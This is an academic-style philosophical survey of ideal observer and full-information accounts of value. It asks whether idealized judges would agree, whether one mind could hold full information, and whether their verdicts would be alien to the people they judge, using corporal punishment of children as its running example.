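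Reformers also need to know what will work. Kellogg thinks that conflict itself can change preferences rooted in habit, and that neither conversation nor the seizure of power explains how people change them. His example is Jack Kevorkian, the American doctor who helped patients to die. Kellogg thinks Kevorkian's 1999 homicide conviction helped to move the debate beyond whether such deaths were suicide or murder. Testini notes that people often know what is right and still don't do it. A headmaster might concede every argument against caning and still cane pupils until parents withdrew their children.

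## Would idealized judges agree?

Firth's definition refers to how *any* ideal observer would react, so it works only if ideal observers react alike. If some would disapprove of caning and others would not, "caning is wrong" is false on his definition. "Caning is right" is also false if it means that any ideal observer would approve. A test of moral change has the same weakness, because neither the new values nor the old ones count as better when admissible judges disagree about which to favour.

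Critics who raise the indeterminacy objection expect that idealization will often fail to produce a single verdict. Different people may still disagree after being idealized. There may also be several equally good ways to idealize one person, or the verdict may depend on the order in which the judge encounters the facts and arguments.

### Different people after idealization

In *Ethical Theory*, Brandt drew on his fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona, whose children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. Adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that might explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, but could not find one. He took this as a sign that people can differ in their basic attitudes even when they agree about the facts. An opponent can reply that knowing about a bird's pain is different from vividly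 imagining it, and that Firth's observer does both. Brandt could not test whether the adults would have changed their minds after vividly imagining the pain.

Thomas Carson also held that ideal observers could disagree. One reason to think so is that two observers could have all of Firth's traits and still differ in how much they mind disorder or suffering. Charles Taliaferro defended an objectivist version of Firth's theory against Carson in 1988, and Carson answered him in *Could Ideal Observers Disagree?* (1989).

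Campbell counts two ideal observers as distinct only if their reactions would differ in at least one circumstance. He then tries to remove whatever could make them differ. An observer with ordinary human quirks might want everyone to raise their left arm at 4.23 on Tuesdays, but nobody would take that as a moral truth. Campbell has a hunch that only one observer is possible if observers have just the psychology that knowledge, rationality and benevolence require. The hunch is doubtful, because two observers could both care impartially about everyone's welfare while only one of them gives extra weight to whoever is worst off. They might then disagree about a rule that terrifies one pupil and slightly helps eighty-nine others.

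### One person with several ideal selves

Indeterminacy can arise even within one person. A teacher might value order, her pupils' trust and the authority of parents. Once she knows all the facts, she sees that no way of running a school fully satisfies all three values. A theorist could make her values coherent by giving up as few of them as possible, or by organising them under the simplest principles. These methods may produce very different ideal selves. One might keep a strict but gentle classroom and leave parents alone, while another might campaign against every form of physical punishment. Both know all the facts and reason without error, but each may find the other's life repellent.

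Preferring the ideal self who is most like the actual teacher may not break the tie, because likeness has no single measure. The theorist could measure it by how many of her values survive, how strongly she held them or how long she had held them, and these measures may favor different selves. It is also hard to say why likeness should matter, since the theorist idealized the teacher because her actual values might rest on mistakes.

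### The order in which arguments arrive

Suppose a father accepts a moral principle if it fits those he already holds, and otherwise rejects it. He hears one argument that nobody may strike a person who cannot strike back, and another that parents alone decide how to correct their children. If he hears them in that order, he accepts the rule against striking and rejects unlimited parental authority, because it would permit him to hit his son. If he hears them in the opposite order, he accepts parental authority and rejects the rule against striking. He hears the same arguments and his principles are consistent either way, but he reaches opposite conclusions about whether he may hit his son.

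The order in which real people read moral dilemmas affects their judgements, and expertise does not seem to prevent this. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that order affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers went on to endorse.

The order in which a judge considers facts or arguments is a more serious problem for some theories than for others. Firth's observer knows everything at once, so he doesn't learn the facts in any order. Brandt's father rehearses facts over several weeks, and the participants in Kitcher's conversation speak in turn. A defender of these theories can let the judge go back and reconsider, which should remove any effects of forgetting or fatigue. Reconsidering won't help if both sets of principles survive it, as the father's might. An idealized judge could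 in theory try every order, although ten arguments can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. The theorist would still need a rule for combining the results.

### Smith's case for convergence

The best-known argument that idealized judges would agree is in Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). Hubin explains in *Converging on values* (1999) that Smith wanted to reconcile the objectivity of moral statements with their power to motivate, given that motivation depends on people's desires. Smith's solution relies on normative reasons, which depend on what a fully rational agent would want the actual agent to do. This resembles Railton's ideal advisor, except that Smith thought fully rational advisors would all want the same things.

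Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, sets out Smith's conditions for full rationality. The agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes using imagination, finding means to one's ends, and working out what an end amounts to, such as what would make an evening entertaining. Smith adds that the agent must not suffer from depression or apathy, and must want her desires to be coherent and justified as a whole. None of these conditions specifies a desire she must end up with, so convergence is not true by definition.

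Smith makes two claims about such agents. The first is the conceptual claim that there are normative reasons only if all fully rational agents would converge in their desires. He argues that people could not really disagree about reasons if each meant only "a reason for me". He also argues that a person's reasons would be arbitrary if they depended on the desires she happened to start with, and that this would undermine their authority.

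Smith also claims that we can have some confidence that convergence would occur. Moral argument tends to produce agreement, and he thinks the best explanation is that people are converging on "a set of extremely unobvious" moral truths that reason alone can discover. He adds that focusing on disputes hides how much people already agree, as their shared use of words like "cruel" and "brave" suggests. Argument has also helped end disputes that once seemed hopeless, and some of the remaining disagreement clearly comes from poor reasoning.

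Smith answers the objection that differences of taste would keep rational agents from agreeing by treating a person's tastes as part of her circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, and no amount of information seems likely to change that. But he can agree that if he preferred wine, a bar that sold good wine would give him a reason to go there. Rational agents could therefore agree about what anyone with a given set of tastes should do, even though their own tastes differ.

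*Convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) defends Smith by comparing desires with beliefs that people hold independently of experience. On one view, such a belief is true if everyone would accept it after making their beliefs as informed, coherent and unified as possible. The paper argues that we have just as much reason to expect convergence among coherent desires as among coherent beliefs. This comparison helps Smith only if we are already confident that the beliefs would converge. We have good evidence that mathematical beliefs would, because mathematicians from very different cultures accept the same proofs, but the history of ethics contains no evidence as clear.

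### Sobel's reply

Sobel accepts that Smith can handle mere tastes, such as a dislike of spinach, which a man is willing to eat if he comes to like it. The difficulty comes from what Allan Gibbard called ideals. Someone whose ideals include opposing cruelty, for example, wants not to be cruel even if she comes to enjoy it. For Smith's agents to converge fully, they would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and share all the same ideals.

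This requires more than moral agreement. Some people want to dress well even when they don't feel like it, but don't think it would be immoral or irrational for others to disagree. Full rationality would have to eliminate such personal ideals. A headmaster may want to remain strict even if he grows soft with age, while a colleague treats her own strictness as a habit she could happily lose. They can agree on every fact about their pupils and still want different things for themselves in the same circumstances.

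Sobel then rejects the conceptual claim. Two people who debate whether a particular teacher has a reason to stop caning are both discussing what that teacher would want after proper deliberation, and one of them can be wrong about it, just as people can be wrong about what red wine does to the body. On arbitrariness, Sobel replies that liking chocolate ice cream more than vanilla is enough to give him a reason to choose it. If reasons required full convergence, a single rational dissenter would mean that nobody had a reason to avoid pain.

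Sobel replies to Smith's optimism that, historically, much of the moral argument that produced agreement contained errors of fact or logic. It was often addressed to people who were poorly placed to object or who already shared the speaker's moral vocabulary and education. Some speakers persuaded others for reasons unrelated to the quality of their arguments. Smith would need a series of cases in which facts and sound reasoning led radically different cultures to agree. Even these would be limited evidence, because Smith's claim covers all possible rational agents. Sobel notes that if only actual people counted, we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters.

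The spread of laws against caning would be such a case only with evidence about its causes. Sobel shows that past agreement gives us little reason to expect idealized judges to agree, though he does not show that they would disagree. A test that depends on their agreement needs some reason to expect it.

People can keep their moral commitments without knowing whether idealized judges would agree. Lenman argues in *Michael Smith and the Daleks* that Smith has not shown that these commitments presuppose that people expect convergence. A reformer can be wholly committed to protecting children from beatings and still suspect that some coherent, well-informed person would not care. But if she also claims that the new code is better because idealized judges would favour it, she has to say which judges she means.

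### Letting the actual person choose

If a person has several ideal selves, she could let them vote on what she should do. But she could never carry out the complicated count needed to find the result, and the majority might support the same action for conflicting reasons. She might reasonably feel no motivation to do what the majority recommended.

Under a 2022 proposal, the actual person decides which ideal self has authority. Suppose the teacher could survey all her ideal selves, each with full information and a coherent plan for her life, and choose which one to become. On this view, she should do what that self would want her to do. The chosen self is like a trustee, with her as the beneficiary. It acts on its own understanding of her interests and does not have to follow her present wishes.

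The person can have the final decision even though she is confused and poorly informed, because she chooses only among ideal selves who have already corrected the mistakes that made idealization necessary. Any choice she makes among them is therefore rational. But she can't excuse every change of mind by saying that some ideal self would have approved. If she commits to one plan today, tomorrow's ideal selves will be idealized versions of a person who has made that commitment, and there may no longer be one who favors the plan she rejected.

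Letting a person choose her own ideal self is a plausible way to decide how she should live, provided she would make a definite choice. It is less useful for judging a change in a society's values. A grandmother may choose an ideal self who trusts parents to discipline their children, while her granddaughter chooses one who cannot bear to see a child afraid. Each woman has a definite answer, but their answers conflict.

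### Three codes and four idealizations

Suppose the society has three possible codes:

- **The school code** allows both teachers and parents to beat children.
- **The home code** allows only parents to do so.
- **The full ban** allows no one to do so.

The judge is the grandmother's ideal advisor, and every version of the advisor knows the same facts. A theorist can vary whether the advisor first imagines the life of a beaten child or that of an exhausted parent. The theorist can also resolve conflicts among the grandmother's values by giving up as few as possible or by adopting the simplest principles. Suppose all four combinations are equally good idealizations, and they give these rankings:

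| Imagined first | How conflicts are resolved | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Fewest values given up | Full ban, home code, school code |
| Child | Simplest principles | Full ban, home code, school code |
| Parent | Fewest values given up | Home code, full ban, school code |
| Parent | Simplest principles | Home code, school code, full ban |

In the last row, the advisor has adopted the principle that parents decide how to correct their own children. The school code breaks this principle because teachers can beat a child without asking the parents, but it still leaves parents free to decide at home, which the full ban does not.

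All four advisors prefer the home code to the school code, so if the society stops teachers from beating pupils, the test counts the change as an improvement. If it later stops parents too, two advisors favour the change and two oppose it, so the test gives no verdict. The same is true if a later government repeals the full ban and restores the home code. The test also gives no verdict if a society moves directly from the school code to the full ban, because the last advisor prefers the school code.

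The lack of a verdict does not mean that the home code and the full ban are equally good. Suppose the government adds free classes for parents to the full ban, and all four advisors think this makes the ban slightly better. If the two codes were equally good, the improved ban would be better than the home code. But the advisors who started with the parent may still prefer the home code, in which case the test would still give no verdict.

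A vote can produce an answer here. Suppose each advisor gives two points to its favourite code, one to the next and none to the last. The home code wins with six points, against five for the full ban and one for the school code. But if a theorist divides one of the advisors who favour the ban into three slightly different versions with the same ranking, the ban beats the home code by nine points to eight. The result changes without any new fact about children, and there is no obvious correct number of idealizations. People are easier to count, but combining many people's extrapolated wishes still requires choosing a voting rule.

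### What is left of the claim of improvement?

The simplest reply is to accept only unanimous verdicts. On this rule, the change from the school code to the home code is an improvement, and the change to a full ban is neither an improvement nor a decline. Ben-Moshe quotes Carson making a similar point, that if all ideal observers would agree about only some moral issues, the theory supports a view between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism, with objectively correct answers to some moral questions. Campbell mentions a version for acts, on which an act is obligatory if all observers agree on it, and if they disagree between two acts, people may do either.

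Requiring unanimity protects claims of improvement from the indeterminacy objection, but it also makes them easy to defeat, because adding an admissible idealization can remove a verdict but never create one. If even one coherent, fully informed judge liked to see pupils suffer and preferred a school code that allowed caning for that reason, the test could no longer endorse banning it. Defenders of the unanimity rule therefore have to exclude such a judge without simply declaring that his values are wrong.

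The rule also means different things on the two readings of the test. On the constitutive reading, a split means neither code is better, so a campaigner who insists the full ban is an improvement is mistaken. On the evidential reading, she may be right, and the split shows only that the judges are unreliable on this question. A realist can therefore accept the lack of a verdict more easily than someone who thinks the verdict makes one code better.

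Another reply is to accept, as Lewis was prepared to, that what counts as better is relative to a population. The full ban could then be better relative to one generation and worse relative to another. Progress would still be possible. *Ideality and Relativity in Aesthetics* (2006) notes that improvement in taste requires change in the right direction, and tries to reconcile this with relativism by using Hume's idea of an ideal agent. A population could likewise move towards or away from its own idealized verdict, and could be wrong about what that verdict is.

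But the granddaughter usually wants to claim more than that the ban is better relative to people like her. *Foundations for Moral Relativism* gives the example of the Kikuyu, who accept female circumcision, and the Mbuti, who condemn it. On a relativist account, they disagree in practice about how to treat young women, but there is no claim that one group affirms and the other denies. The same would be true of the grandmother and granddaughter when they argued about smacking.

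James Dreier suggests a partial defence in his discussion of relativists who think moral words work like "here" or "I". Two people in different places can disagree about whether something is "here" if their conversation picks out an area that includes them both. Similarly, the two women could disagree about the school code if they appeal to the standards they share. Their idealized judges agree about that code, so the woman who defends it would be wrong. Dreier thinks such defences leave part of the problem of disagreement unsolved. In this example, the problem remains for the full ban, where the women's standards do not overlap.

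A third option is to treat "better" as vague, like "tall" or "bald". On a common theory of vagueness, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, and false if it is false on all of them. Each idealization would be one way of making "better" precise. It is then true that the home code is better than the school code, and neither true nor false that the full ban is better than the home code. Unlike the unanimity rule on its constitutive reading, this option does not make the campaigner mistaken. But it has an odd result. Since every advisor ranks either the full ban or the home code above the other, one of them is definitely better, although there is no fact about which.

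Calling the disagreement a case of vagueness also seems to misdescribe it. If two people agree on how many hairs a man has, they can see that arguing further about whether he is bald is pointless. But the grandmother and granddaughter could agree on every fact about smacking and still think it mattered a great deal which of them was right.

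## Can one mind hold full information?

The grandmother's four advisors ranked the codes differently even though each knew what it is like both to be a beaten child and to be an exhausted parent. In the mid-1990s, two philosophers argued that nobody could know all such things and still be in a position to judge. If they are right, a fully informed judge is impossible, and such a judge's approval can't be what makes a change of values an improvement.

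### Why descriptions may not be enough

Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, although he would love it if he tried it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, uses this case to explain why theories like Railton's require information. The information is meant to let a person form desires based on what the options would be like.

A written description may not show a person what an option would be like. In a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, Mary, a scientist, learns every physical fact about colour while living in a black-and-white room, and seems to learn something more when she first sees red. David Lewis thought she gains abilities, such as being able to imagine red, but learns no new fact. The difference hardly matters for a moral judge, since someone who cannot imagine a child's fear is badly placed to weigh it, whether they lack a fact or an ability.

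Pain and taste are fairly easy to imagine because most adults have felt something similar. A whole way of life is harder. Suppose a woman has spent her life in one devout village and never wanted to leave. A restless lawyer in the city might learn a very long list of facts about her days and still not know how good that life is for her. If people can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, the village woman's ideal advisor would have to live every life open to her.

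### Living the lives one after another

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) considers two ways an advisor could learn what different lives are like. In the serial version, she lives them in sequence and remembers the earlier ones. If she spent sixty years as a city lawyer and then sixty as a villager, she would kneel in the village church remembering theatres, a divorce and arguments with atheists. The actual villager has no such memories, so the advisor would learn only what village life is like for a former lawyer. If she lived in the village first, her memories of it would affect how she experienced the city.

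Stephen Campbell's *Phenomenal Well-Being* (2006) gives a simpler example. If every life open to a person includes 1963, the news of John F. Kennedy's assassination will have its full effect on the advisor only the first time she hears it.

People who compare ice creams have a mild version of this problem, since a flavour may seem worse after mint chocolate chip than after lima bean. Sobel notes that a careful tester can have people cleanse their palates, arrive equally hungry and try the flavours in different orders. These precautions work because an afternoon of tasting barely changes a person's preferences. Living in a village for sixty years would change the advisor's preferences, so she could start the next life afresh only if she forgot the village.

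### Forgetting the lives and then remembering them

In the amnesia version, the advisor forgets each life before she begins the next, so she experiences each one as the person living it would. When she has finished, all her memories return and she gives her advice.

Sobel objects that this sudden recollection is a new experience, and may be very different from living any of the lives. The villager felt at peace partly because she had never considered living differently. Her advisor remembers that peace, but also forty lives in which she would have found the village stifling. She can report accurately that the villager was content, but how much she values that contentment depends on a point of view the villager never had. Memory and experience can differ in ordinary life too. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman reported in 1999 that people remember varied sequences of experiences more fondly than repetitive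 ones, even though they may enjoy the varied ones less at the time.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author describe another of Sobel's objections, that the process might drive the advisor mad. A theorist can reply by stipulating that the advisor stays sane, but a mind able to absorb a thousand lives might be too different from the villager's to set the standard for what is good for her. Sobel also worried that such an advisor might come to despise the limited person she was advising.

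These objections rest on a more general argument. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), says that the limitations theorists remove play a fundamental part in shaping people's capacity to value things as they do. The villager's devotion to her few neighbours may depend on having only one life and knowing hardly anyone else. An advisor who has loved thousands of people over hundreds of lives may remember that devotion without being able to feel it again.

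### Rosati on perspectives

Specifying that the advisor has all her knowledge at once, as Firth's observer does, could avoid the problems of sequence and amnesia, but Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, gives a reason to think that this would not be enough. She begins with choices between very different paths, such as between a religious and a secular life, or between a life that develops the intellect and one that develops empathy. Whichever path a person takes, she will become someone with different loves and hates, and it is unclear how she could compare the paths beforehand.

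In a review, Norlin (1995) explains Rosati's argument using a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Unlike choosing licorice ice cream over peach, which doesn't change a person's tastes, this choice involves deciding whether to cultivate certain sensibilities or stifle them, and a normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. The obtuse man enjoys speaking his mind because he doesn't notice his friends wince. An advisor who notices can't share his enjoyment, while one who doesn't notice can't appreciate the sympathetic life. An advisor able to appreciate both would have to be such a chameleon that she would have no independent personality with which to prefer either.

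The headmaster's ideal advisor faces the same problem. The headmaster is proud of a silent assembly because to him it shows respect, but a gentler colleague hears the silence and thinks the children are afraid. The advisor would have to experience the silence fully in both ways and then say which kind of school the headmaster should want, and it is unclear whose preference that answer would express.

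This argument is more damaging to ideal advisors than to ideal observers, because Railton's advisor has to remain recognisably the person he advises, while Firth's observer isn't anyone in particular. But if an observer can enter equally into the outlooks of cruel and kind people, his verdict must come from something other than those outlooks, such as the benevolence Campbell gives him.

Economists call a person's preferences about living as somebody else *extended preferences*, and use them to compare how well off different people are. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* argues that complete empathy is impossible, because a spectator cannot acquire some of another person's attributes without changing who she is. The paper proposes that she rely instead on sympathy, meaning care and concern, and it allows sympathetic spectators to differ. The spectator could then care about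 the villager without becoming her, but she would still need to know what is good for the villager, which is what the ideal advisor was supposed to tell us.

Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown a fully informed advisor to be impossible. He thinks she shows only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. Good novelists can write convincingly from the point of view of cruel and kind characters without losing their own opinions of them. This suggests that a person can enter several perspectives and still judge, although a novelist enters each one only partly and briefly.

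### Experiences that change the person who has them

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul raised a related problem about choices that actual people make. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what she cares about. Having a first child can be both. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love their new lives, but that no human could understand them. You don't know what being a vampire is like, so you can't estimate how good it would be for you. You also can't simply consult your present preferences, because becoming a vampire would replace many of them.

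Paul suggests that people can make such choices based on whether they want to discover what the new life would be like. This may help someone decide whether to have a child, but curiosity about a new moral code does not make the code better.

Even hindsight may not help. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes cases in which you will prefer whichever life you choose, and others in which you will prefer the one you didn't. If you marry, for example, you may adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage and decide that yours falls short. If you stay single, you may have less exacting standards and wish you had married. You have no stable point of view from which to compare the two lives, because your standard depends on which one you choose.

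A society may similarly come to prefer whichever code it adopts. After a generation without caning, teachers may find the idea of hitting a child revolting, while teachers across the border who kept the cane find using it more and more natural. Asking people who have lived under both codes raises the same problem as the advisor's serial lives, because they lived under one code before the other.

### Settling for less than full information

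One reply is that a judge can rely on reports. A father who wants to know what a strict boarding school is like can ask former pupils, just as Kawall's zoologist can study bats without being able to echolocate. Paul objects that other people's reports may not tell a particular person how an experience would affect her. This objection matters less for questions about a whole society, because the judge needs to know how a practice such as caning affects pupils in general. Lacking some experiences may even help. An advisor who had lived as a heroin addict would know firsthand how much addicts want heroin, but her memory of the craving might make her advice worse.

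Another possibility is to divide the lives among several minds. Crazy88 and the co-author adapt a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which many versions of a person develop along different paths, then vote and trade with one another. This parliament avoids the need for amnesia, but no member has lived all the other lives, so each may misjudge how its own life compares. The result also depends on who the members are. If most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, insane members could decide the vote.

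The post accepts some error because it proposes a way to estimate what a person values, not a definition of value. An estimate corresponds to the evidential reading of the test, on which a well-briefed judge can provide good evidence even if a fully informed one could not exist. A definition corresponds to the constitutive reading, and a defender of that reading who gives up full information has to describe a less informed judge and explain why that judge's verdict makes a change an improvement.

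Norlin suggests limiting full information to everything the person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know about her options. He thinks Rosati might accept such an account, since she refers to "ordinary optimal conditions" in which a person is free of emotional distress and has the available information. Fumagalli's informed version of preference theory has a similarly modest requirement.

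A theorist could also require only relevant facts, as Brandt did, but that limit is hard to apply to facts that nobody has considered yet. The father can't be sure that an unread study is irrelevant until he knows what it says and how he would respond to it.

Stephen Campbell still requires the judge to experience the lives, but asks her the easier question of which of two lives was more satisfying. She can enter any of a person's possible lives as often as she likes, forgetting herself while she is there. Afterwards she remembers it like a vivid dream and accurately recalls how each moment felt. She then compares the lives in pairs. A life gets two points for a win, one if she can't tell the difference, and none for a loss. Suppose she can't separate life X from life Y, or Y from life Z, but is sure that X was more satisfying than Z. X then gets three points, Y two and Z one, which ranks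 all three.

This answers part of the objection about recall, because a person can report that she was happy without still sharing the outlook that made her happy. The answer assumes that every experience can be ranked on a single scale of satisfaction and that the judge's improved memory is accurate. Even then, the ranking does not show which life the person should want, since, as Campbell allows, someone's most satisfying life might be that of a serial killer.

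### When one fact is worse than none

If full information is out of reach, a judge who has some of the facts does not always do better than one who has none. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) give an example in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, which studies how to reward people or AI models for supplying information when the buyer knows less than the seller. A buyer has to state the probability of an event, and starts at 0.1. A first fact raises her estimate to 0.4. A second fact, which supplies context for the first, lowers it to 0.2.

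Without either fact, the buyer's estimate is 0.1 away from the better-informed one, and with only the first, it is 0.2 away. Suppose 0.2 is the right probability. Under the paper's scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. On average, the uninformed buyer would score −0.545, the half-informed buyer −0.592, and someone who said 0.2 would score −0.500, the best possible average.

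To apply this to a moral question, suppose a country is considering a ban on caning. Most people would support the ban unless they thought it had more than a 30% chance of making schools more violent. At first they put the chance at 10%. Then a newspaper reports that recorded assaults on teachers doubled in a town that had banned the cane, and their estimate rises to 40%. Few people read the follow-up, which explains that the town had started to record shouting as assault. Anyone who read both reports would put the chance at 20%.

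People would support the ban if they had read neither report, oppose it after reading only the first, and support it after reading both. Someone who surveyed them before and after the first report might conclude that they had changed their minds because they were better informed. In one sense they were, since the report was true, but they had moved away from the view they would have held with both facts. Dwelling vividly on the first report, as Brandt recommends, might only strengthen the mistake. Velleman's objection also applies, since much could depend on whether people pictured an injured teacher or a frightened child.

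The example doesn't show that partial information usually misleads people. In its full set of probabilities, once someone has learned the first fact, there is a one-in-three chance that the second will lower the estimate to 0.2 and a two-in-three chance that it will raise it to 0.5, which is much closer to 0.4 than to 0.1. If she interprets evidence correctly and nobody has selected it to influence her, she can therefore expect to do better on average by learning the first fact.

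The risk is greater when someone chooses which facts to share. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that a seller who knows both facts has an incentive to reveal only the first if the reward depends on the information's immediate value to the buyer. A newspaper may have a similar incentive to report on the front page that assaults have doubled and put the explanation on page twelve. A public that knew about this incentive could discount the first report somewhat, but it would still have to guess what the newspaper had left out.

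Learning facts one at a time does not guarantee steady progress either. In another of the paper's examples, a person prefers one of two options, and each of three facts she then learns reverses her preference. After the third fact she prefers the option that full information would favour, as she did after the first. She would therefore choose correctly if she stopped after one fact but wrongly if she stopped after two.

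As a partial remedy, the paper proposes letting buyers get information about a piece of information before they decide whether to buy it. A language model can inspect the offers for them and consult further sources about each offer in turn. Similarly, readers of the first newspaper report could ask how the town counted assaults. But some checks are too expensive. In the example with three facts, the third is so expensive that a seller who knows all three would not reveal even the first, because a rival could refute it cheaply and defending it would cost too much. A campaigner against caning could be in the same position if the study that would answer her critics took twenty years.

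## Would the verdict be alien to the people it judges?

Even if an ideal advisor could know everything relevant and reach a single verdict, the person she advises might understand the verdict, find no mistake in it and still not care about it at all. Critics who raise the alienation objection think such a verdict cannot tell someone what is good for her.

### What is good for someone must be able to matter to her

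Railton himself accepted the requirement behind this objection. In a passage quoted in Hawkins's *Internalism and Prudential Value* (2019), Railton writes that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what that person would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive if rational or aware. He adds that supposing it might never engage that person would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

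Hawkins illustrates the requirement with Samia, a newspaper writer whose acquaintances say that writing is good for her in itself. Their claim is very hard to believe, because writing gives her no pleasure, leaves her depressed and drained, and matters to her only for the wages. Some philosophers reject the requirement and hold that certain things are good for everyone, however people feel about them. Shelly Kagan admits that this view seems to imply that he could be extremely well off while utterly miserable, and he considers a version in which people benefit from these goods only if they enjoy them.

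The requirement cannot be that people already want whatever is good for them, since dehydrated Lonnie wanted milk. Rosati therefore proposed an indirect connection, which she called two-tier internalism. On this view, something is good for a person only if it meets two conditions:

- Under ideal conditions for judging her own good, she would want her actual self to choose it, when she imagines being about to take her actual self's place.
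- Under ordinary optimal conditions, she cares about what she would want under those ideal conditions.

Ordinary optimal conditions exclude states such as sleep, drunkenness, delusion, intense emotion and clinical depression. A teacher might dread a course on keeping order without a cane and still meet both conditions. On a calm evening, she cares what she would want if she understood her situation better, so learning that her ideal advisor wanted her to take the course would give her some motivation to go.

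### Two intuitions that pull apart

Loeb (1995) thought full-information theories had survived many counterexamples because they seem to accommodate two powerful intuitions. The motivational intuition is that a person's good depends on what moves her. The epistemic intuition is that informed motives are better guides to her good than uninformed ones. Loeb argued that no single theory can adequately accommodate both, and that philosophers should give up full-information theories.

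The two intuitions lead to the same verdict about small corrections. In an example that Shemmer adapts from Bernard Williams, a man is about to drink a glass of petrol that he thinks is gin. His informed self wants him to put it down. He would agree as soon as he knew what was in the glass, because he already wants to stay alive.

The epistemic intuition favours giving the informed self more information, including what other ways of living are like. This may make its advice wiser, but each addition may also change its motives, until it no longer has the concerns that made its advice relevant to the actual person and she has no reason to share its opinion. If a theorist stops adding information early, the advice will still appeal to her but may repeat her mistakes.

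### The advisor as a stranger

One of Rosati's arguments shows how a verdict can be alien to the person it judges. Norlin's obtuse man, who doesn't notice his friends wince, may lack empathy and so may not care what an empathetic advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of him would want him to.

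The headmaster could react in the same way to his advisor, who has felt the fear of every pupil the headmaster had caned and can no longer bear the sound of a raised voice. He may reply that this man is a stranger who shares his name. Shemmer quotes Rosati's remark that a person may contend that her fully informed self is "not really her". Rosati also worried that becoming informed might give the advisor traits that make its judgement less trustworthy, since knowledge can also change a character for the worse.

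Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Suppose his ideal advisor, a fully informed version of himself, wants him to go. If the advisor wants this because David already loves music, the advice will appeal to David, but it depends on his present state of mind, and Railton wanted a person's good to be independent of that. If the advisor came to love music only by becoming informed, David may feel nothing for music and have no reason to go. Zhuang adds that if only the ideal David could know that music is good for him, the account risks being circular, because David's good would depend on what David thinks is good for him.

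Zhuang's case against the festival is too quick, because David may go and discover that he loves music. The advice is alien in a more troubling sense if he would attend the whole festival and still feel nothing.

Sobel's worry that an advisor might despise the person she advises leads to an even worse result. Suppose the teacher's advisor has lived hundreds of lives, mastered several sciences and loved people on every continent. She might view a life spent in one village, with ninety noisy pupils and a few books, as many people view severe brain damage, and prefer death to living it. Railton's formula asks what she would want if she were about to take the teacher's place, so her horror would affect her advice. By that formula, death would then be good for a teacher who likes her job and is fond of her neighbours. Defenders of the theory can't blame this result on ignorance or bad reasoning,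 because the advisor is fully informed and reasons well.

### Can the theorist make the advisor less alien?

The simplest repair is to require the advisor to care about the actual person. Shemmer's objection that this makes an account of well-being circular still applies. And although a caring advisor would not feel contempt for the person, their outlooks would still differ. A kind advisor who finds the teacher's life unbearably poor might recommend death out of pity, just as kind people have suffering animals put down.

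The advisor therefore has to adjust for the teacher's tastes. Shemmer describes an informed self who has a trained palate and wants expensive wine, but does not want his actual self to want it, because someone with an untrained palate would not enjoy it enough to justify the price. The advice is sensible, but it relies on an idea of what is worth having for someone with ordinary tastes, which the theory was supposed to explain.

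Another repair is to include a person's ideals among the motives that the theory idealizes. Rosati had objected that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of her motivational system. The young teacher who feels an urge to hit a pupil also wants to be patient, so her advisor would start with both her urge and her ideal of patience.

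This works well when the ideal survives full information. When it does not, the theorist has to choose whether to keep it. Hawkins borrows the example of Miserable Maud, a religious ascetic who avoids pleasure because she thinks it comes from the devil. If the theorist protects Maud's ideal, her advisor can't correct what may be the largest mistake in her life. If the theorist lets full information destroy it, her advisor could be a cheerful hedonist whom she would regard as damned.

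Beaulieu answers that the changes full information produces are beneficial. This is plausible for changes such as losing a false belief about what is in a glass. But in Maud's case, we can call the change beneficial only if we assume that her ideal was bad for her, which is the question the advisor was supposed to settle.

A theorist could also require the actual person to accept the process. Rosati suggested that the advisor need not be, in the ordinary sense, the same person as the one advised, as long as the fully informed standpoint addressed the concerns that led that person to want a wider view. Norlin calls it an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what such an advisor wanted for them.

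Hawkins thinks some people would not accept the verdict as authoritative. People disagree about which conditions make a judgement authoritative, and many calm, sober people trust judgements made without full information. Maud, for example, might trust what she would want after years of prayer but not what she would want after years of sampling pleasures. Two-tier internalism needs ideal conditions that reliably reveal a person's good and that everyone accepts as authoritative. Hawkins argues that no conditions meet both demands, and doubts that any meet even the first.

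Shemmer requires the advisor to be able to justify his advice, which applies the demand for acceptance to each piece of advice separately. The justification must combine goals the person has, or has good reason to have, with evidence that other people could check. The advice about the petrol passes this test.

Shemmer then describes a man who hates gay people, liberals and intellectuals. His informed self has spent two weeks on an island with a gay man, now respects gay people and wants to move to San Francisco. The informed self thinks prejudice is keeping his actual self from being happy, and would like him to change completely. The actual man could only conclude that his informed self had been bewitched or gone mad. The experience on the island caused the change, but it provided no evidence that would require someone with the man's existing goals to change. The informed self therefore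 can't reasonably want him to change, and the theory can't count the change as good for him, although Shemmer expects readers to think it would be.

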